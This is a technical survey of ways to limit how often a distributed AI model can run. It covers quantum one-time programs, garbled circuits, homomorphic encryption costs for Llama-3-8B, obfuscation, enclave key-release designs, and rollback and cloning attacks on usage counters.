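Stambler starts with a code that stores two bits in a single qubit. The holder can recover either bit with a probability of about 0.85, but doing so erases what they would need to recover the other. Stambler encodes two long messages this way, one bit of each per qubit, and adds error correction so that the holder can repair the roughly 15% of bits that come out wrong in the message they choose. The proof assumes that an attacker can apply only a few layers of quantum operations, each between neighbouring qubits, and cannot adjust them in response to measurements. It allows the attacker unlimited ordinary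 computing power and does not rely on any mathematical problem being hard. The honest user's error correction takes exponential time, so the scheme is impractical as it stands.

Qipeng Liu had earlier built one-time memories by assuming that an attacker can keep qubits intact for only a limited time. The holder must choose how to measure the qubits, then learn which results matter by solving a puzzle that takes a known minimum time. An attacker who could preserve the qubits until they had solved the puzzle would get both secrets.

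Stambler reports that Roehsner and colleagues demonstrated one-time programs in the laboratory using pairs of entangled qubits, and that these programs sometimes give the wrong answer. Gupte and colleagues find the results interesting but note that the work lacks a formal definition of security and seems to assume a weaker attacker.

### Sessions that nobody can fork or rewind

Like k-time programs made from garbled circuits, existing schemes carry no state between runs. The owner also has to create and deliver a separate quantum one-time token for each run.

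*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its motivating example is a company that wants to allow restricted access to "a powerful AI model". If a server holds the model, it also holds the state of the conversation, and the customer sees only answers. If the customer runs the model, they might save the state after the third question and try several fourth questions from that point. They might also restore an old state to reset a counter, which is the rollback problem that MLCapsule had.

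The solution starts from one-shot signatures. Anyone can create a quantum state that signs one message, along with a serial number for it, but nobody, not even the state's creator, can make a second working state with the same serial number. The holder can therefore make their own quantum one-time tokens, so the owner doesn't have to send one for each run, and the serial numbers stop the holder from cheating.

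Each step of a session then goes as follows:

1. The holder creates a fresh quantum one-time token for the next step and notes its serial number.
2. They use up the current one to authenticate a package containing their new question, the session's encrypted memory, the owner's program's signature on that memory, and the new serial number.
3. The obfuscated program checks everything, answers the question, updates the memory, and signs the new memory together with the new serial number.

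The encrypted memory and its signature are ordinary data, so the holder can copy them freely. The copies are useless because the signature ties them to a serial number whose quantum one-time token works for only one input. To fork or rewind the conversation, the holder would need to use that token for two different inputs or forge a signature.

A k-time program can now keep a counter in its memory and stop when the counter reaches k. It could instead keep a running total of cost and reject any question that would push the total over a budget, which suits language models better than counting runs.

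The size of what the owner issues and the time needed to create it grow only polylogarithmically with k, meaning no faster than a fixed power of log k. For example, a counter up to 10,000 needs 14 bits, and one up to a billion needs 30. The size also depends on the length of the program's code rather than its running time, and garbled circuits have neither advantage.

Liu and colleagues also describe pay-per-use programs, which have no limit set in advance. The customer runs the model as often as they like and later asks the program for a signed statement of the total cost. The program then stops permanently, so the customer can't keep using it unbilled. Customers can't understate their bill, but nothing in the scheme makes them ask for one, so the owner would presumably also need a contract or a deposit.

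A holder can transfer the rest of a session to someone else. The recipient creates a quantum one-time token and sends its serial number, and the holder uses up their own token to sign the session over. Someone who has used 300 of 1,000 runs can transfer the other 700. The transfer requires only ordinary messages, as does issuing the program, so the owner needs no quantum equipment. Because sessions can be transferred, a limit on the number of runs does not by itself control who makes them.

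The guarantee extends the single effective query. At any time, the holder can have information about only one path through the session. They can step back by reversing the latest computation, and a reversed run doesn't count towards the total. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a holder can sometimes obtain deterministic outputs and still reverse the run. A k-time chatbot would therefore limit how many stories someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could generate, but not how many predictable yes-or-no answers they could get.

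### The ideal obfuscator

The general results by Gunn and Movassagh, by Gupte and colleagues, and by Liu and colleagues all treat the classical program as a black box that anyone can run, even on superpositions of inputs, but whose code reveals nothing. Real software never fully meets this condition. The closest realistic substitute is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that the obfuscated forms of two equivalent programs look alike, so the proofs do not automatically hold when it replaces the black box.

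A weakness in the obfuscation matters more than any weakness in the quantum part. The quantum state controls permission to run the model, but the model is inside the obfuscated program. Anyone who recovered the weights from that program could run the model without a quantum one-time token.

Results without the black box are said to be in the "plain model", and they cover much less:

- Gupte and colleagues built one-time programs for certain pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random. They assume that indistinguishability obfuscation withstands quantum attack and that a standard problem about noisy equations is hard.
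- They used similar techniques for one-time proofs, which let someone prove a single true statement without revealing why it is true.
- Other researchers had already obtained one-time signing from indistinguishability obfuscation.

Liu and colleagues cite two further papers from 2026 that improve the assumptions needed for pseudorandom functions, and leave a plain-model version of their own session programs as an open problem.

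In a negative result, Gupte and colleagues constructed, under standard assumptions, a family of encryption programs with high min-entropy that cannot be made one-time in the plain model. An attacker who has the actual code can run it on encrypted data and extract a secret that black-box access would never reveal. The result rules out a general method for all randomised programs, but it does not show that language models cannot be protected, because the programs were contrived for the purpose. A proof for language models would have to use something specific about them, and no such proof has appeared.

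In *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, Gupte and colleagues suggest using a form of indistinguishability obfuscation for quantum programs that keep an internal state between runs. If this obfuscation existed in the plain model, it would give the best possible security among testable programs. So far, they have constructed it only with the help of a black box.

Copy protection, a related idea that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2009, depends on the same kind of assumption. It uses a quantum state that lets the holder run a program as often as they like but not make a second working copy. An owner who sold 500 copies would know that at most 500 were in use, but not how much anyone used them. Given a black box, copy protection is possible for every program that users cannot reconstruct from its answers. In the plain model, some of these programs cannot be protected, and Gunn and Movassagh list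 only a few specific functions for which anyone has succeeded.

### Storing and sending quantum states

A customer who buys quantum one-time tokens has to keep the qubits intact until using them, which could be months later. The owner also has to deliver the qubits, over a quantum connection or in a physical container. Gunn and Movassagh note that the customer's machine could instead prepare the state through an exchange of ordinary messages, but they consider the protocol too complex for near-term quantum devices.

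Stambler (2025), in *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement*, constructs one-time programs that can be kept without long-term quantum storage. They work even if the underlying quantum states give a wrong result almost half the time, with modest overhead. The construction assumes a black box that accepts only classical inputs and measures any superposition it receives. As Liu and colleagues point out, this requires additional assumptions about hardware, which the quantum state was supposed to make unnecessary.

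## What the cryptography costs when it is built

The one-time programs built so far handle small jobs, such as scoring a DNA file. Researchers have also run language models on encrypted data, which takes thousands of times as long as running them normally. One-time programs are limited by the size of the garbled circuit, homomorphic encryption by computing time, and multi-party computation by the amount of data the parties exchange.

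### A genetic test that runs once

Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *One-Time Programs made Practical*, built one-time programs from Intel hardware that cost less than $500. Their example is a company that sells a test for breast cancer risk. The company wants to hide which places in the genome it checks, and to stop a customer who buys one test from using it on other people. The customer doesn't want to send anyone their DNA. So the company ships the customer a whole computer, which gives one result and then won't run again.

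In this simple test, the company's secret is an 880-bit list of 22 genetic variants linked to the gene BRCA1, each with a risk score. The customer's input is a file of 701,478 variants, or about 22 million bits. The program goes through the file and adds up the scores of the variants that match.

Two pieces of hardware enforce the limit. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) suspends everything else on the computer and runs a single program, after checking that nobody has altered it. A separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, stores a flag that only this program can read or change. The program flips the flag before it does anything else, so if it crashes halfway through, the customer loses their only run.

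Zhao and colleagues built two versions. One runs the whole test inside TXT. The other uses TXT only in place of the one-time memories, and the customer then evaluates a garbled circuit outside it.

| | Whole test inside TXT | Garbled circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Company's set-up | 5.6 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Customer's run | 33 seconds | 57 minutes |

The garbled version needed more memory than the test computer had, so it was evaluated on a server with 40 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The circuit took up 11 GB, even though the calculation was simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. Doubling the output length from 16 bits to 32 would have increased the circuit's size to 18 GB.

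The garbled version did better when the company's secret was large and the customer's input small, as they would be for a language model with a short prompt. With a 224,000-bit input and an 88,000-bit secret, the TXT version took 15 minutes and the garbled version about 35 seconds. But the security chip took up most of those 15 minutes because it unlocked the company's records one at a time. Zhao and colleagues point out that the chip could protect a single master key instead. The secret was also only 11 kilobytes, so the experiment shows little about a secret the size of a language model.

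Both versions also assume a customer with limited skills and equipment. Zhao and colleagues allow for someone who taps the pins on the motherboard or copies the hard drive, but not for someone who can image the inside of a chip.

### Password counters as one-time memories

Many phones already contain a simple device that protects an encryption key with a password, counts wrong guesses, and erases the key after a set number of them. *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (Eldridge, Goel and colleagues, 2022) calls it a counter lockbox. Apple and Google build lockboxes into phones and also use them in the data centres that protect customers' backups.

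A lockbox holds one secret, while a one-time memory holds two and gives out either one. Eldridge and colleagues therefore use 2ℓ lockboxes for each bit of the program's input, each allowing one attempt. The owner sets half to open with the password 0 and half with the password 1, then shuffles them. Recovering the garbled circuit's label for 0 requires the keys from all the boxes with password 0, and recovering the label for 1 requires the keys from all the boxes with password 1.

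Suppose ℓ is 2 and the four passwords are 1, 0, 0, 1. An honest holder whose input bit is 0 tries 0 on every box. The second and third boxes open and together give the label for 0, while the first and fourth erase their keys.

A cheat who wants both labels has to open all four boxes, and so must guess which two have the password 0. There are six ways to choose two boxes out of four, so the chance of success is 1 in 6. In general it is

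ℓ! × ℓ! / (2ℓ)!

With ℓ = 10, or 20 lockboxes per bit, the chance falls to 1 in 184,756 for each input bit. Getting both labels for any one bit is enough to run the program on a second input, so for a 192-bit input the chance could be up to 192 times as high, or about 1 in 960. Reducing it below 1 in 2^50, about one in a quadrillion, would take 62 lockboxes per bit, or 11,904 in all.

Their main construction needs fewer lockboxes because it tolerates some cheating. The holder first encodes the input with an error-correcting code, in which any two valid inputs differ in many places, so someone who obtains both labels in a few of them still cannot turn one valid input into another. Eldridge and colleagues published the number of lockboxes for several input lengths, all at the 1 in 2^50 level. They estimated that each lockbox costs about $0.30, because a $300 iPad seemed to support up to 1,024.

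| Input length | Lockboxes | Cost at $0.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 192 bits | 7,224 | $2,200 |
| 256 bits | 10,528 | $3,200 |
| 560 bits | 18,228 | $5,500 |
| 5,000 bits | 113,440 | $34,000 |
| 300,000 bits | 5,885,760 | $1.8 million |

At around 20 lockboxes per bit, a single run with a 3,000-character prompt would need roughly half a million lockboxes, which would take nearly 500 iPads. Using them would also be difficult in practice, because Apple intends the lockboxes in its devices for its own operating system, and cloud versions are limited to one per account or phone number.

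Another variant would need only 10,528 lockboxes for an input of any length, because the holder would enter a 256-bit summary of the input. But it requires slow public-key operations inside the garbled circuit for every bit of the original input, and Eldridge and colleagues consider it mainly of theoretical interest for now. They think one-time programs are within reach for short inputs such as passwords, simplified fingerprints or 160-bit Bitcoin addresses. They also offer their figures as safety guidance for companies deciding how many lockboxes to let app developers use, since criminals could use one-time programs too.

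### The size of a garbled language model

Lockboxes deliver only the labels for the input. The owner still has to supply the garbled circuit, which is a much bigger problem for a language model. The order-of-magnitude estimate below is for one token from Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model from 2024.

1. *Bytes per gate.* XOR gates add nothing to the size of a modern garbled circuit and AND gates account for nearly all of it, as Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*. The standard method, called half gates, uses two 128-bit strings for each AND gate, or 32 bytes. *AuthOr* (2025) still takes it as the baseline for a newer technique.
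2. *Gates per multiplication.* Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the school method takes 64 AND gates to multiply the individual bits and 56 to add up the rows. Adding the product to a running total takes about 30 more, which makes 150.
3. *Multiplications per token.* The model uses each weight about once for each token, so there are about 8 billion.

Multiplying these together gives

8 billion × 150 × 32 bytes ≈ 38 terabytes

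At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 8 GB, so the circuit for one token is nearly 5,000 times as large as the model. Sending the circuit at a gigabyte per second would take almost 11 hours. A 128-token prompt with a 128-token answer would need about 10 petabytes. More efficient circuits could reduce the total, but the parts of the model left out here, such as the attention mechanism, would add to it.

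Cruder weights would help a great deal. Jandali and colleagues describe a system called XONN, in which every weight and every intermediate value is either +1 or −1. Multiplication then needs only the free kind of gate, and counting the results takes roughly one AND gate per weight. By the same arithmetic, a token would take about 256 GB. But they tested XONN mainly on image classifiers, and a network has to be retrained or fine-tuned to work with such coarse numbers.

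A garbled circuit cannot be reused, so a new one must be sent for every run. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) measured the data sent when running a tiny two-layer network. The garbled version sent 3.54 MiB per run. The homomorphic version sent about 150 MiB once and then about 1 MiB per run, so after 60 runs it had sent less in total.

For these reasons, systems built for large networks usually keep the big matrix multiplications out of garbled circuits. The more efficient methods need the owner to take part in the run.

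### Counting by taking part

Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation can both limit use because the customer cannot get an answer without the owner's participation. The owner can therefore count the runs and refuse further ones.

In two-party computation, the owner has the weights and the customer has the prompt. They split the numbers in the calculation into random-looking shares. The number 5 might become 17 for one party and −12 for the other. Each party can add shares on its own, but they must exchange messages to multiply two shared numbers or apply the model's more complicated functions. If the owner stops replying, the customer is left with meaningless shares.

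With homomorphic encryption, the customer usually encrypts the prompt with their own key and sends it to the owner's server. The server runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted answer for the customer to decrypt. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that its system does not hide the length of the input or the number of tokens generated, so an owner could set a token budget as well as count requests. But the owner cannot read the prompts or the answers, so it cannot check what customers are using the model for.

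This arrangement gives customers privacy, but it leaves the model on the owner's server and does not necessarily protect the weights from anyone else. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as public and aims to protect only the prompt and what the model computes from it.

The roles could also be reversed, with the owner encrypting the weights under its own key and giving them to the holder, who would run the model and send each encrypted result back for decryption. The owner could count the decryptions, but it would have to be available for every answer and would need some assurance that it was decrypting an answer and not the weights. This would also be slower than the homomorphic systems measured below, which all use unencrypted weights, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number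 by an unencrypted one.

### Time and data for language models

The encryption scheme that these systems use, CKKS, can only add, multiply and shift lists of encrypted numbers, so engineers have to approximate every other function in the model with those operations. Each multiplication uses up part of a fixed allowance, and restoring it takes a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping. In Cerium, Llama-3-8B needs 5,890 bootstraps to read a 128-token prompt, which is about a hundred words. The model's encoded weights would take up 112 TB, but Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to 982 GB.

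On one H100, an Nvidia accelerator common in data centres, Cerium took 370 seconds to read the prompt and produce the first token, compared with 0.03 seconds for ordinary inference. Fan and colleagues got nearly the same time for encrypted inference with different software. In the newest results, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time on one H100 to 94.5 seconds. Its software automatically plans how to divide the work among several accelerators.

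Writing an answer is harder to speed up than reading a prompt because a model can read all the tokens of a prompt together but has to write its answer one token at a time. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cachemir* that an encrypted list has room for many more numbers than one token needs, so simple methods waste most of the work. They fill the spare room with copies of the data and keep an encrypted record of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to process them again. Each new token takes just under 100 seconds, so an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, would take around 11 hours.

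Two-party computation is similarly slow. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took roughly 8 minutes without accelerators to generate one token from LLaMA-7B, an older model of about the same size.

| Who measured it | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues, no encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 0.03 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Same | 1 H100 | 370 seconds |
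| Jayashankar and colleagues | Same | 8 B200s | 43 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Same | 1 H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Same | 1 H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Same | 8 H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Same | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one new token | GPU | Under 100 seconds |
| Lu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, one new token | Ordinary processors | About 8 minutes |

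Another homomorphic system, *MOAI* (2026), takes about 24 seconds per layer to run Llama-3-8B on a one-token input, or about 13 minutes for all 32 layers. Three large matrix multiplications in each layer take three-quarters of that time, so the basic arithmetic is slow even without counting bootstrapping.

Multi-party computation also requires the parties to exchange a lot of data. Lu and colleagues needed 6.4 GB to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base, a much smaller language model from 2018. Earlier systems needed 34 to 77 GB. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption for some steps and multi-party computation for others. It exchanges 1.4 to 30 times less data during the multi-party steps than earlier combined systems, and runs BERT-Base 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as homomorphic encryption alone. Some fast two-party systems prepare key material in advance, and *FuseFSS*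 (2026) counts the time to generate this material and its size as part of each inference.

These speeds could suit work that can wait. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest a hospital assessing disease risk from genetic data, or a law firm searching a client's documents over several weeks. The speeds are less suitable for chatbots. In a 2026 tutorial, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi describe existing systems as "far from practical deployment" and list complete text generation under encryption as an unsolved problem.

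### How large is the overhead?

One essay on using encryption to contain dangerous AI put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. As a rough check on that range, each row below compares encrypted and ordinary inference on a single accelerator of the same type, using the ordinary times that Jayashankar and colleagues measured. THOR is a 2025 system.

| Model and system | Encrypted | Ordinary | Ratio |
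|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, a small image classifier, Cerium | 0.62 seconds | 0.003 seconds | 200 |
| BERT-Base, THOR | 602 seconds | 0.009 seconds | 67,000 |
| BERT-Base, TurboFHE | 24.6 seconds | 0.009 seconds | 2,700 |
| Llama-3-8B, Cerium | 370 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 12,000 |
| Llama-3-8B, TurboFHE | 94.5 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 3,000 |

The language models fall in the lower part of the essay's range, and the image classifier falls below it. A factor of a million is far too pessimistic for inference with current software. However, the essay was mainly about training models under encryption, which none of these systems does.

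The ratios probably understate the cost to a business, because an ordinary server answers many customers at once, whereas these tests gave one encrypted request the whole machine. Adding accelerators shortens the wait but increases the total accelerator time. TurboFHE took 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, or 202 seconds of accelerator time, more than twice what it used on one. The enclave in MLCapsule, by contrast, slowed its image classifiers by a factor of about two at most.

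### Would special chips close the gap?

Supporters of homomorphic encryption hope that chips designed for it will make it much faster. Several research groups have designed such chips, and Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium with three of the designs (CraterLake, ARK and Cinnamon). Running on eight B200s, a newer Nvidia accelerator, Cerium roughly matched CraterLake's speed and took 4.4 times as long as the fastest version of Cinnamon. The figures for the specialized chips came from simulations.

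If a 4.4-fold gain applied to Llama-3-8B, it would cut Cerium's time on eight B200s from 43 seconds to about 10, still some 500 times as long as ordinary inference on one B200. Jayashankar and colleagues also say that the special designs cannot run a model this large, because it doesn't fit in their memory and they can't load data from outside while running.

Memory also limits speed. Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025), in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, found that encrypted calculations do only about one operation for every ten bytes they fetch from memory. A chip with faster arithmetic would therefore spend much of its time waiting for data. They argue for new ways of encoding the numbers. The choice of algorithm already makes a large difference, since one matrix multiplication from Llama-3-8B took them 947 seconds with one method and 69 seconds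 with another.

Most of the measured progress so far has come from software. THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on an A100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2020. *Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025) took 100.5 seconds on a single GPU. Cerium then took 66 seconds on an A100, and TurboFHE took 24.6. Newer general-purpose accelerators have done little to narrow the gap with ordinary inference because they speed that up too. On an A100, Cerium runs Llama-3-8B about 14,000 times slower than ordinary inference, and on both the H100 and the B200 it is about 12,000 times slower.

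A specialized chip could reduce the overhead because it would speed up only the encrypted calculation. The essay suggests that several breakthroughs in chips and algorithms might eventually reduce it to between 10 and 100 times. None of the published results for a language model comes close to that.

### The state of obfuscation

Quantum one-time tokens require putting the whole model inside an obfuscated program, and obfuscation is much further from practical use than homomorphic encryption. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that in one early line of constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original program. Researchers later reduced this to s^5.

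Even the improved version raises a program's size to the fifth power, ignoring constant factors. A program of size 1,000 would become one of size 10^15. The computation for one token from Llama-3-8B, estimated above at about 10^12 AND gates, would become a program of size 10^60, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

Newer constructions rely on firmer assumptions. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve indistinguishability obfuscation for all ordinary programs under well-founded assumptions. Their result guarantees polynomial overhead, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size s, but growth as fast as s^5 would still be impractical. A 2025 construction called Diamond iO replaces some of the most computationally demanding encryption steps with simpler matrix operations. Its total size also has only a polynomial bound, which doesn't establish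 how large an obfuscated language model would be.

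## Enclaves: how they work and what they cost

A model can run at close to normal speed inside an enclave because its weights are readable there, so it doesn't need the heavy extra computation of working on encrypted numbers.

Several companies have published ways to run a model in an enclave on someone else's machine without revealing the weights to the machine's owner. Limiting how often the model runs there is harder because of the rollback problem that MLCapsule had.

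### How the key reaches the enclave

The owner can give the holder the encrypted weights straight away, because they are useless without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for releasing the key in June 2025, and Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes much the same procedure for models on a customer's machines. If a hospital buys ten thousand runs of a model to use on its own server, the release goes roughly like this:

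1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital. The decryption key stays in a key service, a system that stores keys and releases them only under set conditions.
2. The hospital starts the enclave program. The hardware computes a hash of the program, called a measurement.
3. The enclave asks for the key and receives a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The processor and the accelerator sign statements that cover the measurement, the challenge, the temporary public key and the state of the hardware.
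5. The key service, or a verifier working with it, checks the signatures and compares the measurement, firmware and settings with the owner's approved list.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts taking requests.

The challenge stops the hospital from reusing a statement recorded earlier, when the machine was in an approved state. The temporary key ties the release to one running enclave, so another program on the same server could intercept the reply but not read it. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* also calls for a log of key releases that leaves out prompts, answers and weights.

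The accelerator has to be part of the protected area because it does most of the computing. In the strictest arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, only the accelerator's enclave can obtain the decryption key, and the processor passes along data it cannot read. Alternatively, an enclave on the processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. An accelerator without these security features can still be attached to the processor's enclave, but the weights then travel to it unencrypted, an approach the two companies call "not airtight".

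Even Nvidia's H100, which has these features, encrypts neither its own memory nor the fast NVLink connections between accelerators, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

### Who checks the program, and who runs the key service

The enclave program is not secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as a generic loader that can run many different models, and warn against putting any secrets in it, since anyone who has the program can reverse-engineer it. Because both sides can inspect it, the owner can check that it doesn't leak the weights, and the hospital can check that it doesn't send out patient records.

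Whoever compiles the source code could add something to the program, so reading the code is not enough. The most direct remedy is a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into exactly the same program. Each party can then compile the code and compare the result with the version in use.

Where the key service runs matters just as much. Running it in the same cloud as the model is convenient, but the cloud company could use it to decrypt the weights, as could someone who took over the owner's account. The owner could instead run the service on its own machine, which then needs a secure connection to the enclave. Running the service inside the enclave is the most secure option and among the hardest to build.

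Nvidia's procedure puts the key service on the customer's premises, which suits a hospital that wants to work without an outside connection. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the protection fails if anyone other than the model's owner controls the key service and only software rules guard it. An on-site key service therefore needs its own hardware protection.

For especially risky models, the two companies suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs the key. They also stress that owners must remove retired enclave programs from the key service's approved list. Otherwise, a holder could go back to a version with a known flaw and expose the weights.

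### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. Existing products mostly protect a customer's data from whoever runs the model, but an OPAQUE executive said the new standard "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The model's owner signs a set of conditions, and a key broker releases the key only to a workload that meets them. The owner can withdraw access later, but this presumably takes effect at the next key request, since a running workload already has the key.

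OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds. It also built its software twice, independently, and got identical output across 5,948 files.

The public demonstration tests much less. It runs the broker and the workload as one ordinary Python program, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the accompanying suite pass, but they test only the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic checks on the accelerator. An owner who wanted to know whether a particular hospital's server was safe would have to test that server separately.

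Pogorelec also points out that, in every scheme of this kind, anyone who extracts a signing key from the hardware can sign statements that look exactly like genuine ones. OPAQUE acknowledges that physical attacks on these chips are real and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

### Making the limit part of the program

The approved program can enforce rules as well as run the model. Suppose it contains this line:

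`if runs >= 10000: return error`

The hospital could raise the limit from 10000 to 100000 in seconds, but the altered program would have a different hash. That hash would not be on the key service's approved list, so the service would withhold the key and the hospital could not run the model. Altering an expiry date or a filter that refuses certain requests would fail for the same reason.

This makes enclaves one of the few ways to limit what a model is used for on a machine that the model's owner doesn't control. Unlike a server that runs a model under homomorphic encryption, a filter inside an enclave can read the prompt, and it can reject the prompt without showing it to the owner. Attestation identifies the program that is running, but it doesn't show whether the program has bugs or how well it recognises misuse. The hardware takes the measurement when the program starts, so the measurement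 would not reveal that someone had later taken over the program through a flaw. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the program small, with as little outside code as possible.

In 2018, Hanzlik and colleagues put MLCapsule's run limit inside the attested program. They proved that, assuming ideal hardware and secure encryption, a user could learn no more about the weights than by sending the same queries to the owner's server.

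Hanzlik and colleagues also tested several defences inside the enclave. One was a filter against queries designed to reveal how a model was built. They trained it on 4,500 such queries and 4,500 ordinary images of handwritten digits, then tested it on 500 of each. It caught every attack query, blocked no ordinary images and added less than a millisecond per run. But they warn that the attack was not disguised, and that a stealthier one could be much harder to detect.

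Another defence, developed by other researchers, compares each query with earlier ones to look for attempts to copy the model. With 3,000 earlier queries on record, it took about 35 milliseconds for a small image and 2.2 seconds for a larger photograph of a traffic sign.

MLCapsule ran on an earlier generation of hardware. Its enclave had about 90 MB of usable memory, so it had to load the network one layer at a time. A current B200 accelerator has 183 GB and reserves 700 MB just for running in confidential mode. The idea of enforcing the owner's rules with attested code is still current, and the weakness in the counter remains.

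### Why counting is harder than secrecy

Restoring an old copy of a usage count erases the record of every run since that copy was made. This could happen in MLCapsule, because an old file recording 12 runs still passes every check for tampering. Restoring an old copy of the encrypted weights does no harm, because it is as unreadable as the latest copy.

Current hardware can detect someone putting old data back into an enclave's memory while the enclave is running. But as Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman explain in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, this protection covers a program only during execution. Once the power is off, someone can replace the program's saved state with an older version undetected. This weakness also affects the defence that compares queries, because it depends on a saved record, but not a filter that judges each request separately.

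The holder might also start two copies of the same enclave, each with its own counter. Both would be genuine and count correctly, but the hospital would get 20,000 runs instead of 10,000. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) call this cloning in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*. They treat it separately from rollback because a reliable record of the latest state does not by itself prevent cloning.

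Enclaves unrelated to AI also have this problem. In *A trail of flipping bits*, the security company Trail of Bits (2023) discusses an enclave that encrypts signing keys with a method that becomes unsafe after about four billion uses of the same secret key. The enclave therefore needs to count how many times it has used the key, which the company calls "basically impossible". That is true of an enclave with only an ordinary disk, but researchers have found ways to count with some help from outside the enclave.

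### Counters that only move forward

Matetic (2017) described two basic remedies in a talk on a system called *ROTE*. The machine can have permanent memory that the holder cannot roll back, or a separate trusted server can track the latest state.

The first remedy is usually a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new value with the state. When it restarts, it compares the stored value with the counter. If the counter is at 57 and the stored value is 12, the state is old and the enclave rejects it.

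Intel once offered such counters for SGX, but they were slow. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured about 60 milliseconds per increase and cites another measurement of 95, which allows only about a dozen increases a second. MLCapsule could have tolerated that delay, since one increase per run would have added only about 5% to the time of its larger image classifier. A modern server can produce more than a thousand tokens a second, far too many to count individually this way, but an enclave could add up the tokens and save the total once per request.

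According to *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting stored data, the counters in SGX and in separate security chips were slow and wore out quickly. *CRISP* instead uses the replay-protected memory built into some flash storage, which is faster and lasts much longer. An owner who had built on Intel's counters might have had to switch anyway, because the SGX software kit for Linux lacks the functions for using them, according to Intel's support page *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* (last reviewed in 2021).

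The second remedy avoids slow hardware by asking other machines to remember:

- In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues had several processors keep counters for one another, because they found that a single machine could not prevent rollback efficiently.
- The 2017 collective-memory system has the enclave's users keep track of its history together. It was between 96 and 2,063 times as fast as Intel's counters, but a counter detects a rollback immediately.
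- *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a service that records a fingerprint of each program's files whenever they change. A program can then keep its count in an ordinary file, which was about 100,000 times as fast as using Intel's counters directly.

Their designers did not plan for a holder who wants to cheat on a usage limit. Users who share a database all want to know if someone has tampered with it, but a hospital that gains extra runs from a rollback has no reason to report it. Using a group of processors helps little if the hospital owns all of them. *ROTE* keeps its counters in the processors' working memory, which *Trust Management as a Service* describes as less robust than a hardware counter. PALÆMON relies on a hardware counter to protect itself, so it does not remove the need for one. If the model's owner runs the service, the hospital cannot easily restore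 the service's old state, but it needs a connection to the owner and loses the offline use it wanted.

A strict counter can also obstruct an honest holder. If the hospital restores a backup after a disk failure, the enclave will reject the backup as out of date. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes letting operators roll an application back for good reason, in a way that others can audit.

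### Keyfort

Wilde and colleagues built the most complete published remedy, a toolkit called Keyfort, for cars and small connected devices. They consider an attacker who owns the device. Carmakers sell features by subscription and set speed limits in software, and the driver has both physical access to the car and the most to gain from resetting these settings. A hospital with an AI model on its own server is in much the same position.

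Keyfort adds about 750 lines of code to the security monitor, the trusted firmware that manages enclaves on processors with the open RISC-V design. It prevents several ways of getting around a limit:

- The monitor keeps monotonic counters, which an enclave can use to recognise an old saved state.
- It allows one running copy of each enclave by default. A developer can permit more, and the attestation statement includes the maximum, so an owner can check it before releasing a key.
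- It records the latest installed version of each program and refuses to start older ones.
- It can move an enclave's state to another device without ever letting both copies run. A customer who replaced a machine could keep their unused runs without doubling them.

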